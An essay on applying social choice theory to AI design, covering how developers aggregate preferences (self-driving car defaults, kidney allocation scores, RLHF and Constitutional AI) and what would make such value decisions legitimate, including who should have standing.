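# Social choice and the legitimacy of AI design decisions: whose values count

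## The choices about values made when an AI system is built

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into a single decision. It was first developed for elections and committees. Over the past decade researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence, because a system that serves many people often has to act in one way when those people want different things. Usually the developer chooses which way, through work that looks like engineering, such as choosing a default, setting a weight, or writing instructions for the people who rate a chatbot's answers. Social choice theory provides names and methods for these steps. Whether the resulting decision is legitimate is a separate question. A decision is legitimate if someone with the right to make it did so in a way that those bound by it have reason to accept, even when they disagree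 with the result.

### A default speed and a kidney score

Setting the default speed for a fleet of self-driving cars involves a choice about values. Driving faster saves the occupants time, while driving slower saves energy and spares everyone else some pollution. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) cites an estimate that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13%, which adds up to a great deal across a global fleet. The manufacturer can let occupants pick a speed, but some of them never will, so the car needs a default. An engineer might have the car learn one from its occupants' habits, but this seemingly neutral method gives people outside the car no say.

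The engineer also has to decide how to find out what the occupants want. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that infers her preferences from her driving will speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will save energy. If the whole fleet has one default, someone must also decide how to combine the answers. If two occupants want 60 miles per hour and a third wants 90, the average is 70, which none of them asked for, and the median is 60.

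In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the allocation rules for donated organs, has been working on a composite score that would rank everyone waiting for a kidney. Each attribute of a patient, such as medical urgency or time on the waiting list, earns points on a scale, and a weight sets how much those points count. An ethics paper from OPTN (2021) separates the clinical and operational decisions in such a score, which rest on evidence, from the "values-based decisions". Choosing the weights involves values because different weights can change who comes first even when the medical facts stay the same. In an invented case, patient A scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.2 for waiting time, and patient B scores 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6 on urgency and 0.4 on waiting time, A comes first by 0.62 to 0.54. If the weights are swapped, B comes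 first by 0.66 to 0.48.

OPTN ran a public exercise to inform the weights. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 participants compared pairs drawn from eight attributes, rating how much more one should count than the other on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9. About 65% of them were transplant hospital professionals and 10% were patients. Four days in, OPTN changed its description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other candidate was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. Larkin gives two sets of overall weights. One pools all the answers, so it leans towards the hospital professionals. The other counts six groups equally, so the group made up of the general public and "other", roughly four people (1% of participants), counts as much as some 280 hospital professionals. It is hard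 to call either version neutral. The answers were only advice to the kidney committee, which kept the decision and also had to consider its own priorities and the law. In January 2025 OPTN had ten attributes serving five goals and was still working on the weights.

### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

After its first training, a language model produces likely continuations of text, which may be false, abusive or irrelevant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model further to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version, in which people picked the best of four outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes their work in enough detail to show who decided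 what. After initial training on example answers written by people, the procedure has four steps.

1. *Sample outputs.* The developer gathers prompts and has the model write several answers to each. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from its own customers.
2. *Collect comparisons.* People say which answers they prefer. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
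3. *Fit a reward model.* The developer trains a second model to give each answer *y* a single number *r*(*y*), such that differences between the numbers predict people's choices:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that the higher-scoring answer will win about 88% of the time. Fitting means adjusting the numbers until the recorded comparisons are as probable as possible.

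4. *Train against it.* The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

For the second step, OpenAI had to choose whom to ask and what to ask them. It hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, after a screening test that partly measured how closely they agreed with the researchers. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asks for something dangerous, a contractor comparing the same two answers could prefer one under the first instruction and the other under the second.

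The third step combines the raters' preferences, though this is easy to miss. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but most comparisons went to only one contractor, so the data could seldom show which prompts divided people. The reward model still gives each answer a single number. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap in reward is about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the fourth step under ideal conditions. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power β*r*, where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If a model starts out giving A and B equally often, it will give A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 10. A setting that no rater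 sees can therefore mean that users almost never get the answer a sizeable minority preferred.

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to a particular group of people for a particular application. They do not claim that researchers, contractors or customers are the right source of preferences.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presents a method from the AI company Anthropic for training a model with a short list of written principles. The model drafts an answer, uses a principle to criticise and rewrite it, and is then trained on the rewritten version. In a second stage, an AI model compares pairs of answers using the same principles. Its choices replace people's judgments about harm in the data used to fit the reward model, but the judgments about helpfulness still come from people.

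Bai and colleagues used ten or so principles partly because a short list is far easier to read than tens of thousands of ratings. They chose the word "constitution" partly to stress that a developer cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if those principles stay hidden. The researchers say they picked theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. The procedure draws a principle at random for each revision, which is one of several possible ways to combine principles that conflict.

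### The vocabulary of social choice

Social choice theory describes all these situations with the same terms. The *alternatives* are the options a group chooses from. The *voters* are the people whose preferences count, whether they cast ballots or rate chatbot answers for pay. A *profile* is the list of every voter's preferences over the alternatives. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns any profile into one collective decision or ranking.

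Say that a user asks a chatbot about assisted dying. It could decline to discuss the matter (A), set out both sides (B) or give an opinion (C). Three raters produce this profile:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

An obvious way to combine the raters' preferences is to let the majority decide each pair. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the rule yields no best answer. A reward model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each answer a single numerical score. If it were fitted to these three raters' preferences, with every pair compared equally often, it would give all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters had no preference among them.

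*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the alternatives in an election are the candidates, whereas for an AI system someone has to define them. Whoever does so limits what the group can choose. In principle, people could vote on every possible setting of a neural network's parameters, but nobody could understand the options. They could instead vote on individual responses, as in RLHF, on written principles, or on probability distributions over responses, since a chatbot need not answer a controversial question the same way every time.

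*Computational* social choice also studies whether a procedure will work when a computer has to run it for thousands of people. In *Computational Social Choice*, Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) give the example of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Many cities fund the projects with the most votes, and in some of them a well-organised group captured a large part of the budget. Computer scientists designed an alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, which gives groups of voters influence in proportion to their size. The small Polish city of Wieliczka tried it first, and others followed. But Baumeister and colleagues complain that most of the field's work has remained theoretical.

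Part of the field studies how much computation a rule needs, because a rule that looks fair can take too long to compute. Kidney exchange is an example, although Baumeister and colleagues place it in a neighbouring field. Patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and a program searches for the best set of swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, note that once a swap may involve three or more patient-donor pairs, the search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, exchanges use specialised optimisation software. Which set counts as "best" depends on weights, which a committee chooses ad hoc in many exchanges.

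The other worry is manipulation. When the US National Science Foundation changed how it allocated telescope time, the new mechanism turned out to be open to strategic behaviour by its users. A procedure that works well with honest answers may work badly once people learn how it treats their answers.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides the choices in any such design into three kinds. *Standing* concerns whose values the procedure counts. *Measurement* concerns how to find out what those values are, whether by asking people, watching what they do, or consulting a proxy for someone who can't answer. Computer scientists more often call this *elicitation*, which avoids suggesting that a person's values already exist in a form ready to be measured. *Aggregation* concerns how to combine many people's values into one result.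 In the car example, these are the decisions to consult only occupants, to record their driving, and to take the average.

Baum argues that the question of who should count, and how, cannot be left to the procedure itself, however capable the system, because a procedure can reconsider its rules only by using the rules it started with. He gives the example of women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to let them have it. A developer who consults nobody and builds in their own ethical view has also made a decision about standing, by giving it only to themselves.

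Baum thinks this weakens the case for social choice, because part of the appeal of following "society's values" was that designers would not have to impose their own, and society has no single aggregate view to follow. He would rather people focus on the three choices than on whether an AI should use social choice at all. His argument is a stronger objection to developers who hoped to avoid ethics altogether than to those who consult people because they think those affected should have a say. The latter still have to make the three choices, but they were not trying to avoid them.

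The three-part division has no separate category for the alternatives. A developer who gives everyone standing, asks them carefully and counts their answers fairly still decides a good deal by choosing which answers or principles they can vote on. Conitzer and colleagues treat that choice as a separate question.

### From Condorcet to language models

The circle among the three raters is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who documented it in 1785. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda promoted a different method, which scores each alternative by how many others each voter ranks below it. Modern social choice theory dates from 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, no rule for combining rankings can meet a few reasonable-sounding demands unless one voter is a dictator. Much of the later theory is about which demand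 to give up. Computer scientists began working on the subject in large numbers around the turn of the century, and they have held a regular workshop on it since 2006.

For a long time, people writing about the ethics of AI hardly discussed how to combine many people's values. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Others wanted machines to learn morality by imitating people, much as children do. Both ideas require someone to combine many people's values. Yet Baum found only one brief discussion of social choice when he searched these literatures for his paper, which was accepted in 2017 and appeared in a journal issue in 2020. A 2020 DeepMind post listed social choice as one of three ways to align AI with people who disagree. The other two were to look for moral beliefs that people everywhere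 share, and to ask what principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

RLHF made social choice a practical concern for AI companies, which were now combining people's preferences as a routine part of training. Conitzer and colleagues wrote their position paper after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They asked which humans judge the outputs, by what criteria, and how developers combine the judgments. They argued that social choice theory, which has addressed such questions for decades, could help AI developers avoid naive mistakes. In their survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, acts as an aggregation rule whether or not its designers think of it as one, and they list 18 open problems.

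Halpern and colleagues examine what classical social choice theory lacks when it is applied to training a language model. An election has a fixed ballot, but a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, so the developer has to generalize from a few raters' judgments of a few answers to answers, questions and people that the data never covered. The public also uses only the chatbot trained against the reward model, never the reward model itself. Even if the reward model combines people's preferences in a way that has some desirable property, the chatbot may not have that property.

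## What would make such a decision legitimate

Suppose a developer asks a large and varied group of people how its chatbot should handle questions about assisted dying, and combines their answers by a well-studied rule. A user who dislikes the result can still ask why the developer was entitled to settle the matter. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat this as the central question about legitimacy. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, and describe legitimacy as a relation between those who hold power through an automated system and those subject to it. Designers, firms and the people who make decisions with the finished system all hold such power. A single system can therefore involve several parties who each need the right to exercise it.

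### Being right, fair, lawful or popular

We can ask of any power who holds it, how they use it, and what they use it for. Stone and Mittelstadt take this division from the philosopher Seth Lazar and argue that using power well and for good ends does not establish who should hold it. In their example, a brilliant investor has a friend who spends on impulse. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, with care and for the friend's good, but still has no right to manage it.

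A decision can therefore be correct, or have a fair outcome, and still lack legitimacy. The weights in a kidney allocation system might give every group of patients its proper share of organs even though nobody had the right to impose them. Philosophers disagree about whether just institutions can be illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that legitimate institutions may be unjust but just ones are always legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks justice and legitimacy can each exist without the other. For him, justice concerns the social order a state imposes, and legitimacy concerns how the state imposes it.

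Legality comes closer to making a decision legitimate, because people often get their right to decide from a law. But a law can give someone that right only if the lawmaker had the right to make the law. Stone and Mittelstadt mention the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. The state had good reason to enforce that law, and enforcing it was permissible, but this did not give the regime a right to rule.

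Public acceptance is easier to measure than legitimacy, which may be why it is so often used as a substitute. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a regime has authority over them, and many social scientists still do. But someone can call police facial recognition illegitimate while knowing that most people accept it. People's beliefs can also be wrong, as when Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more mistakes like these about automated systems, because people seldom re-examine what they use every day, tend to think of computers as objective, and usually cannot inspect a company's software. Acceptance still matters in practice, since a company that loses it may have to change its behavior, and campaigners can use that as leverage.

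### Consent, results and procedure

John Locke thought that political power needs the consent of those under it. David Hume replied that nearly every actual state began in violence. One response, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is to ask whether people could or would consent under suitable conditions. John Simmons objects that such hypothetical consent shows at most that an institution is morally defensible. He thinks an institution has authority over a particular person only if that person has actually agreed to it.

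Software companies collect actual agreement through their terms of service. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that such agreement confers legitimacy only if people understand what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Often neither condition is met. Few people can follow how a model works, many never learn that someone has used one on them, and a defendant whose court uses a risk score cannot go to another court. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so by this standard they are more often subject to illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimize low-stakes uses. A person who dislikes how one chatbot discusses assisted dying can try another, as long as the market offers one that behaves differently, but someone waiting for a kidney cannot choose a different allocation system.

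In other theories, legitimacy depends on results. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by what they contributed to citizens' happiness. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people serve the reasons they already have better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. An engineer's choice of a self-driving car's default speed might meet this test. Most occupants have reasons both to arrive soon and to limit pollution, and an engineer with good traffic data may balance the two better than they would.

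Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that a theory like Bentham's will convince only those who stand to gain. *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* discusses a different problem raised by Fabienne Peter. If legitimacy depends on a decision's effects, people may have no way to find out whether the decision is legitimate. This is awkward for AI design because users have to decide now whether to accept a decision whose effects can take years to show.

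On a purely procedural view, a decision is legitimate if it came from a fair procedure, whatever its content. When people disagree deeply about which outcomes are good, a fair way to resolve the disagreement may be all they can agree on. David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is fair too. The early version of constitutional AI was close to his example because it drew a principle at random for each revision. A random draw favours no principle, but it also gives nobody any influence over the result.

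Defenders of democracy answer that voting is fair in a way that flipping a coin is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this answer. Thomas Christiano argues that only a democracy publicly treats people as equals, while Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff argue that only a democracy avoids subordinating some citizens to the decisions of others. Estlund combines procedure with results. He wants a procedure that reaches good decisions better than chance and about as well as any other procedure, and he wants people of every qualified point of view to be able to accept that it does.

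Stone and Mittelstadt think the right way to make a power legitimate depends on the kind of power and the drawbacks of each method, so they do not choose one theory for every system.

### The argument for social choice

The argument for using social choice in AI design is mainly procedural, and it has three premises:

1. The design decision settles contested questions of value for many people.
2. Those people are entitled to a say in it.
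3. A procedure that counts their views gives them a say.
4. So the result of the procedure has a claim on them that the designer's own choice would lack.

The first premise is true of many decisions, including some that nobody in the company thinks of as decisions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how annotators judge which of two outputs is better, a task in which written principles leave them a lot of latitude. An annotator who puts reducing a patient's anxiety first will prefer different answers from one who ranks it lower. The paper compares annotators to judges, who also apply abstract principles to hard cases, and argues that annotators have too much discretion and get too little scrutiny.

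A design decision does not fully settle the matter where users can change a setting or switch to another product. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) suggests that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful forms of AI, while systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need democratic endorsement. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) argues that some uses of AI must meet a standard of public justification. Stone and Mittelstadt take Gabriel to mean systems that have become part of society's basic structure. The argument probably covers a kidney allocation score but not the tone of a recipe assistant.

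Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. It rests on what Baum calls the *procedural justification* for social choice, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, as in the American slogan "no taxation without representation". He cites Yudkowsky's view that the people who program an AI have no prior claim to a bigger vote than everybody else. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, research scientists at Google DeepMind, told the magazine Nautilus that everyone these technologies will affect should have a say in the principles that govern them.

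As it stands, this premise covers too much. A girl who chooses her birthday dinner affects her brother, and Stone and Mittelstadt think she can ignore his preferences. A more careful version is based on unequal power. If a few employees can set rules for millions of people who have no control over them, the employees stand above those people, and this needs justification even if they use their position well. Kolodny's and Viehoff's arguments about subordination support this version. Someone who judges legitimacy by results will reply that people are entitled to a good system and have no separate claim to a vote. The examples of the investor and the friend count against that reply, though perhaps not decisively, since its defenders can say that managing one's own money is a special case. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't settle who is entitled to a say.

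Many actual procedures fail the third premise. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors gave their views on InstructGPT's answers, but nobody had chosen them to speak for the people who would use the model. Stone and Mittelstadt say that democratic authorisation requires equal influence, meaning that each person can affect the outcome as much as anyone else. A system with millions of users needs representatives. Following Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt say these representatives must answer to the public so that they do not become a new set of superiors. The public should choose them, determine the policies they carry out and be able to contest what they do. The public has none of these powers over survey respondents or paid raters.

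Gabriel also separates two ways of taking many people's views into account. A system can collect preferences and combine them continuously, or people can arrive at principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement. RLHF resembles the first. Raters choose which of two answers they prefer, but they don't agree to the general pattern the reward model learns from thousands of such choices, and they will probably never see it.

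Gabriel thinks a democratic vote can make principles that are already well justified binding in a way they otherwise would not be, because it shows that people have actively endorsed them.

This is hard to apply to someone who voted against the principles. Gabriel cites Simmons here, but Simmons holds that only a person's own consent creates authority over them, and an outvoted person has not consented to the principles. Jean-Jacques Rousseau believed that the losers would learn from the vote that they had been mistaken about the common good, which is a lot to ask of them. The argument from equality works better. The losers had as much influence as anyone else, so nobody has placed themselves above them. That supports a modest version of the conclusion, that the losers have a reason to let the decision stand until the group changes it, even if they still think it is wrong. They would not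 have had this reason if the designer had decided alone.

Even the modest version needs the further premise that whoever ran the procedure had the right to run it and to act on the result.

### Other reasons to consult people

Baum lists two justifications for social choice besides the procedural one. In the *abstention justification*, designers would rather not deal with ethics themselves, so they pass the problem to society. Baum connects this to a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI researchers have shown little interest in the social impacts of their work. But designers still have to decide about standing, measurement and aggregation, and their wish to avoid ethics gives nobody else a reason to accept the result.

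The *wise-crowd justification* is that combining many people's views gives better results than relying on one person's. Baum asks what "better" means here. If it meant better according to the crowd, the claim would be circular, so the standard has to come from an ethical view that the designer adopts beforehand. The procedural justification was meant to avoid relying on the designer's view, so a developer who offers both justifications needs to explain how they fit together.

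The Condorcet jury theorem puts the wise-crowd idea in mathematical form. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of three voters will then be right about 65% of the time:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

With 101 voters the figure rises to about 98%. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. Baum mentions Nick Bostrom's worry that large segments of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", in which case larger groups would make worse moral decisions. The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer, and it doesn't help decide what would make one answer about assisted dying correct.

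Cristina Lafont objects to any defence of democracy that rests on the accuracy of its decisions, because it implies that once someone has identified the right answer, everyone else should defer to them. By that reasoning, a developer whose model could predict the right answers better than a crowd would no longer need to consult the crowd.

Conitzer and colleagues make a more limited claim about accuracy. They expect a principled use of social choice to produce more accurate feedback on questions of truthfulness, broader buy-in, and a fairer system, because it takes in the views of more people. Baum's circle does not arise for questions of truthfulness, because their answers do not depend on the vote. They reason that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important, which is plausible for factual errors in a chatbot's answers but does not carry over easily to its values. Buy-in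 is a form of public acceptance, which is useful in practice but does not prove legitimacy. Of the three benefits, only fairness could give people a reason to accept a result they dislike, and whether it does depends on the premises above.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, offer a rival account. They propose that developers align AI with principles that come from fair processes. They argue that two familiar goals for an AI system, to follow people's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties in many domains. They also think both goals have the wrong kind of justification, because people have different underlying beliefs about value and neither goal takes seriously the need to justify a system's operation to everyone it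 influences. They say their approach meets this standard of public justification and yields a complete set of principles that are sensitive to context.

Under the social choice argument, people can demand that the procedure count their views, whereas under Gabriel and Keeling's account, they have claims that call for fair treatment, and someone owes them a justification. Counting people's views does not always provide that justification. If 60% of raters like an answer that demeans the other 40%, telling the 40% that they were outvoted does not justify the answer to them.

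One candidate for a fair process is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position in society they will have. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Compared with participants who knew their position, those behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed their choice on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater attention to fairness, and rule out political orientation and attitudes to risk as explanations. So the veil changes what people choose, in roughly the way Rawls expected. But many people who will live with an AI system took no part in any such exercise, and it is less clear why the participants' choice should bind them.

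The main dispute is whether reasons that everyone can share are enough to settle the details. Rawls required such reasons for the essentials of a constitution, and he thought that many political questions, perhaps most, were less fundamental. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that AI design is full of these more detailed questions. For example, making a program that predicts reoffending stricter will send more people to prison who would have done no harm, while making it more lenient will free more people who will reoffend. Reasonable people weigh these errors differently, partly because they disagree about how prison affects someone's job, family and mental health. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for systems used within a fairly uniform group, such as some professions. Gabriel and Keeling's claim to completeness covers far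 more than these two cases.

The kidney score suggests how the two approaches could fit together. Reasons that everyone can share would presumably rule out giving a patient points for being rich, but they are unlikely to settle whether urgency should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.4. A vote could settle that, within limits set by the shared reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Rawls that allows this, in which shared reasons have to justify only the procedure, and the procedure then justifies the decisions it produces. Voting would be one fair procedure among others. Gabriel said in 2020 that voting could be combined with the veil of ignorance and with a search for principles that different cultures share.

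### A company's right to decide

Neither counting people's views nor giving them reasons explains why a private company should be the one to make the decision. Similarly, if an investor polled a friend's other friends about what to do with the friend's money, the investor would still have no right to manage it.

Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate the objection with COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm that judges have used when deciding which defendants to detain before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. They also discuss a trial of GOV.UK Chat, which used ChatGPT to answer the British public's queries about government websites. However convenient it was, it gave OpenAI some control over how people dealt with their own government. Testing such a system only for bias or accuracy does not meet the objection, because it takes the company's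 power for granted.

Companies have a reply, which Stone and Mittelstadt state themselves. People regularly use powers that a legitimate government has already granted, as when firms hire and fire within employment law or lenders set loan conditions. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such powers need no second authorisation, even when a firm uses software to exercise them. By the same reasoning, a company that lawfully sells a chatbot to willing customers may not need anyone's permission to make it cautious.

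Stone and Mittelstadt think the reply fails when AI creates a new relation of power, either by bringing a new party into the decision or by letting an existing party do something substantially different. Johannes Himmelreich disagrees. In his view, AI either works inside systems that were already coercive or does not make coercion more pervasive, so it creates no new need for legitimation. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that a new relation of power needs legitimating whether or not it is more coercive than the old one.

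Their answer fits COMPAS well but is less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot, because legislatures that allowed companies to sell software did not thereby decide how millions of people should hear about assisted dying. But legislatures have not decided that for newspapers either, and publishers choose their own editorial line. If a chatbot is different, it is because of how many people rely on it and how few alternatives they have, and both are matters of degree.

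Where a new power does need authorisation, Stone and Mittelstadt look to existing legislatures and regulators. They reply to the worry that the public lacks expertise by arguing that the public need not make the technical decisions. Parliaments, for example, require insurers to have accreditation and enough capital, and forbid discrimination, but leave insurers to set individual premiums. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that no real democracy gives its citizens equal influence, because differences in wealth and resources carry over into politics. They conclude that legitimacy comes in degrees and that imperfect authorisation is better than none.

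No single legislature governs a chatbot with users in many countries. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane considered a similar problem for global bodies such as the World Trade Organization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they proposed three tests: the body must not contribute to grave injustices, there must be no obvious alternative that would do better, and the body must respect its own guidelines and procedures. They were writing about institutions that handle problems for many states at once, so the tests would need some adjustment for a company that answers to its owners. Under these tests, a body without an electorate can still be more or less legitimate.

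### Three test cases

Suppose a developer consults nobody and builds a system that allocates kidneys better than any committee has, saving more lives and neglecting no group of patients. If only results matter, the developer's decision is legitimate. Simmons would probably say that the system is morally justified but has no authority over patients who never agreed to it. For Stone and Mittelstadt, a complaint remains even when the results are good, but their South African example suggests that it need not be decisive. Hospitals might be right to use the system because it saves more lives, while someone with the right to set the weights takes them over. The complaint also matters in practice, because if the developer changes the weights next year, patients will have no more control over a bad version than they had over the good one.

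Suppose a city gives everyone an equal vote on the AI system that handles applications for public housing, and 70% decide that it will answer only in the majority's language. A pure proceduralist has to call this legitimate. Rawls's distinction allows it to be both legitimate and unjust, which would give the losers a reason to campaign against the rule rather than sabotage it. But Locke held that even consent cannot legitimize an authority that suspends natural law, and Buchanan makes a minimum of justice a condition of legitimacy. The argument from equality also seems to limit what a vote can legitimize. If a vote binds the losers because it treated them as equals, it is a poor basis for a rule that shuts them out of a public service. Protecting them depends partly on how the voting rules are designed.

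In the last case, a company runs a careful public consultation and reserves the right to ignore it. Participants may have the same influence as one another, but the company can override them all, so it still holds the unilateral power that needed legitimating. The company may learn something, and people may like the product better, but they may also wrongly believe that the public decided. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* uses the term "alignment-washing" for alignment processes that create a false sense of ethical compliance, and a consultation of this kind could do the same. A company can reduce the problem by committing in advance to follow the result, or at least to publish its reasons for departing from it. If it breaks that commitment, it fails Buchanan and Keohane's third test.

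An advisory consultation can be genuine. The 431 people who compared kidney attributes for OPTN, for example, were only giving advice. A public body that already has the right to decide can ask for advice and reject some of it without losing legitimacy, but a company that lacks this right does not gain it by consulting people.

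## Who should count

Even a developer that has every right to decide how an AI system behaves and wants to count people's views fairly must decide whose views to count. Baum took the term *standing* from law, where it means the right to bring a case to court. A criterion of standing is a rule for deciding who counts for a particular system. Under the rule "count the users", for example, passengers count for a fleet of cars and hospitals count for a kidney score. Some criteria also give each person a weight.

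Democratic theorists call the question of who should count the *boundary problem*. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, points out that voting doesn't make a decision democratic unless the right group votes, and that it is surprisingly hard to say what makes a group the right one. One of his examples is the Good Friday Agreement, on which Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called both of those electorates arbitrary, though both people could be committed democrats. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question, and most of the work on it is recent.

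### Forty passengers and sixty residents

Suppose a self-driving fleet has 40 regular passengers, and 60 other people live along its route. Thirty passengers want a fast default speed and 10 want a slow one. Among the residents, 12 want the fast speed and 48 want the slow one. Everyone answers honestly and the majority wins, so any difference in the result comes from the choice of who counts.

| Criterion | Who counts | Fast | Slow |
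|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Passengers | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone subject to the system's decisions | Passengers, on a narrow reading of "subject" | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone affected, with equal votes | Passengers and residents | 42 | 58 |
| Citizens of a jurisdiction | Depends on where the border runs | – | – |
| Those competent to judge | Depends on the test | – | – |
| Influence in proportion to stakes, if a resident has a quarter of a passenger's stake | Passengers and residents | 33 | 22 |

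The weight of a quarter in the last row is an assumption. If a resident's vote has weight *w*, fast gets 30 + 12*w* and slow gets 10 + 48*w*, so fast wins whenever *w* is below 5/9, or about 0.56. The operator cannot determine from the votes whether *w* is above or below 5/9.

This gives the operator some room to manipulate the outcome. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that designers can choose whichever ethically defensible option will produce the result they already want. For example, an operator who wants fast cars can say that the people who use a service should decide how it runs, which is a respectable view. A criterion therefore needs a defence that would still persuade someone who didn't know how the vote would turn out.

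### Users and owners

Counting users' values is the easiest option for a company, because it already knows who its users are and needs to keep them happy. There is also a principled case for it, since passengers in a self-driving car pay for the ride, an owner has a property right in the car, and either can usually go elsewhere.

The people a system affects are often not its users. Residents breathe the exhaust of cars they never ride in. The mismatch is worse with a risk score, because a judge uses it but the defendant has the most to lose. Counting users can also give the most influence to whoever uses the system most. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and Baum notes that they soon taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

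Someone who favours counting only users can reply that the law should protect outsiders. Speed limits and pollution rules already protect the residents, and passengers choose only among the options those rules allow. This reply is good where lawmakers have anticipated the system's effects, but weaker for a new fleet whose programming can change its energy use considerably while every car stays within the speed limit.

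### Citizens of a jurisdiction

Another option is to let the citizens of a state or town decide, directly or through their representatives. Song (2012) argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the state should set the limits of the *demos*, the group entitled to rule itself. This is practical because states already have electoral rolls, courts and parliaments, and citizens can vote out the people who decide for them.

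The obvious difficulty with counting only citizens is that effects cross borders. Arrhenius imagines Americans voting in a referendum to test a nuclear weapon near the border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. If only citizens count, nobody has grounds to complain about how the Americans drew up the electorate. He also cites a real case, the Barsebäck nuclear plant on the Swedish coast. Sweden's parliament controlled the choice of site, although all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres and the Danes had hardly any democratic influence. The fleet could produce the same situation. If the passengers all live in the town that licenses the cars, and the route runs through the next town, the licensing town's citizens will choose the fast option by 30 to 10 and the next town's residents will have no vote.

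Borders also don't help decide who should count when people disagree about the borders themselves. *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues more generally that a theory cannot explain both what makes power legitimate and where a people's boundaries lie if it assumes that a bounded people existed before politics began.

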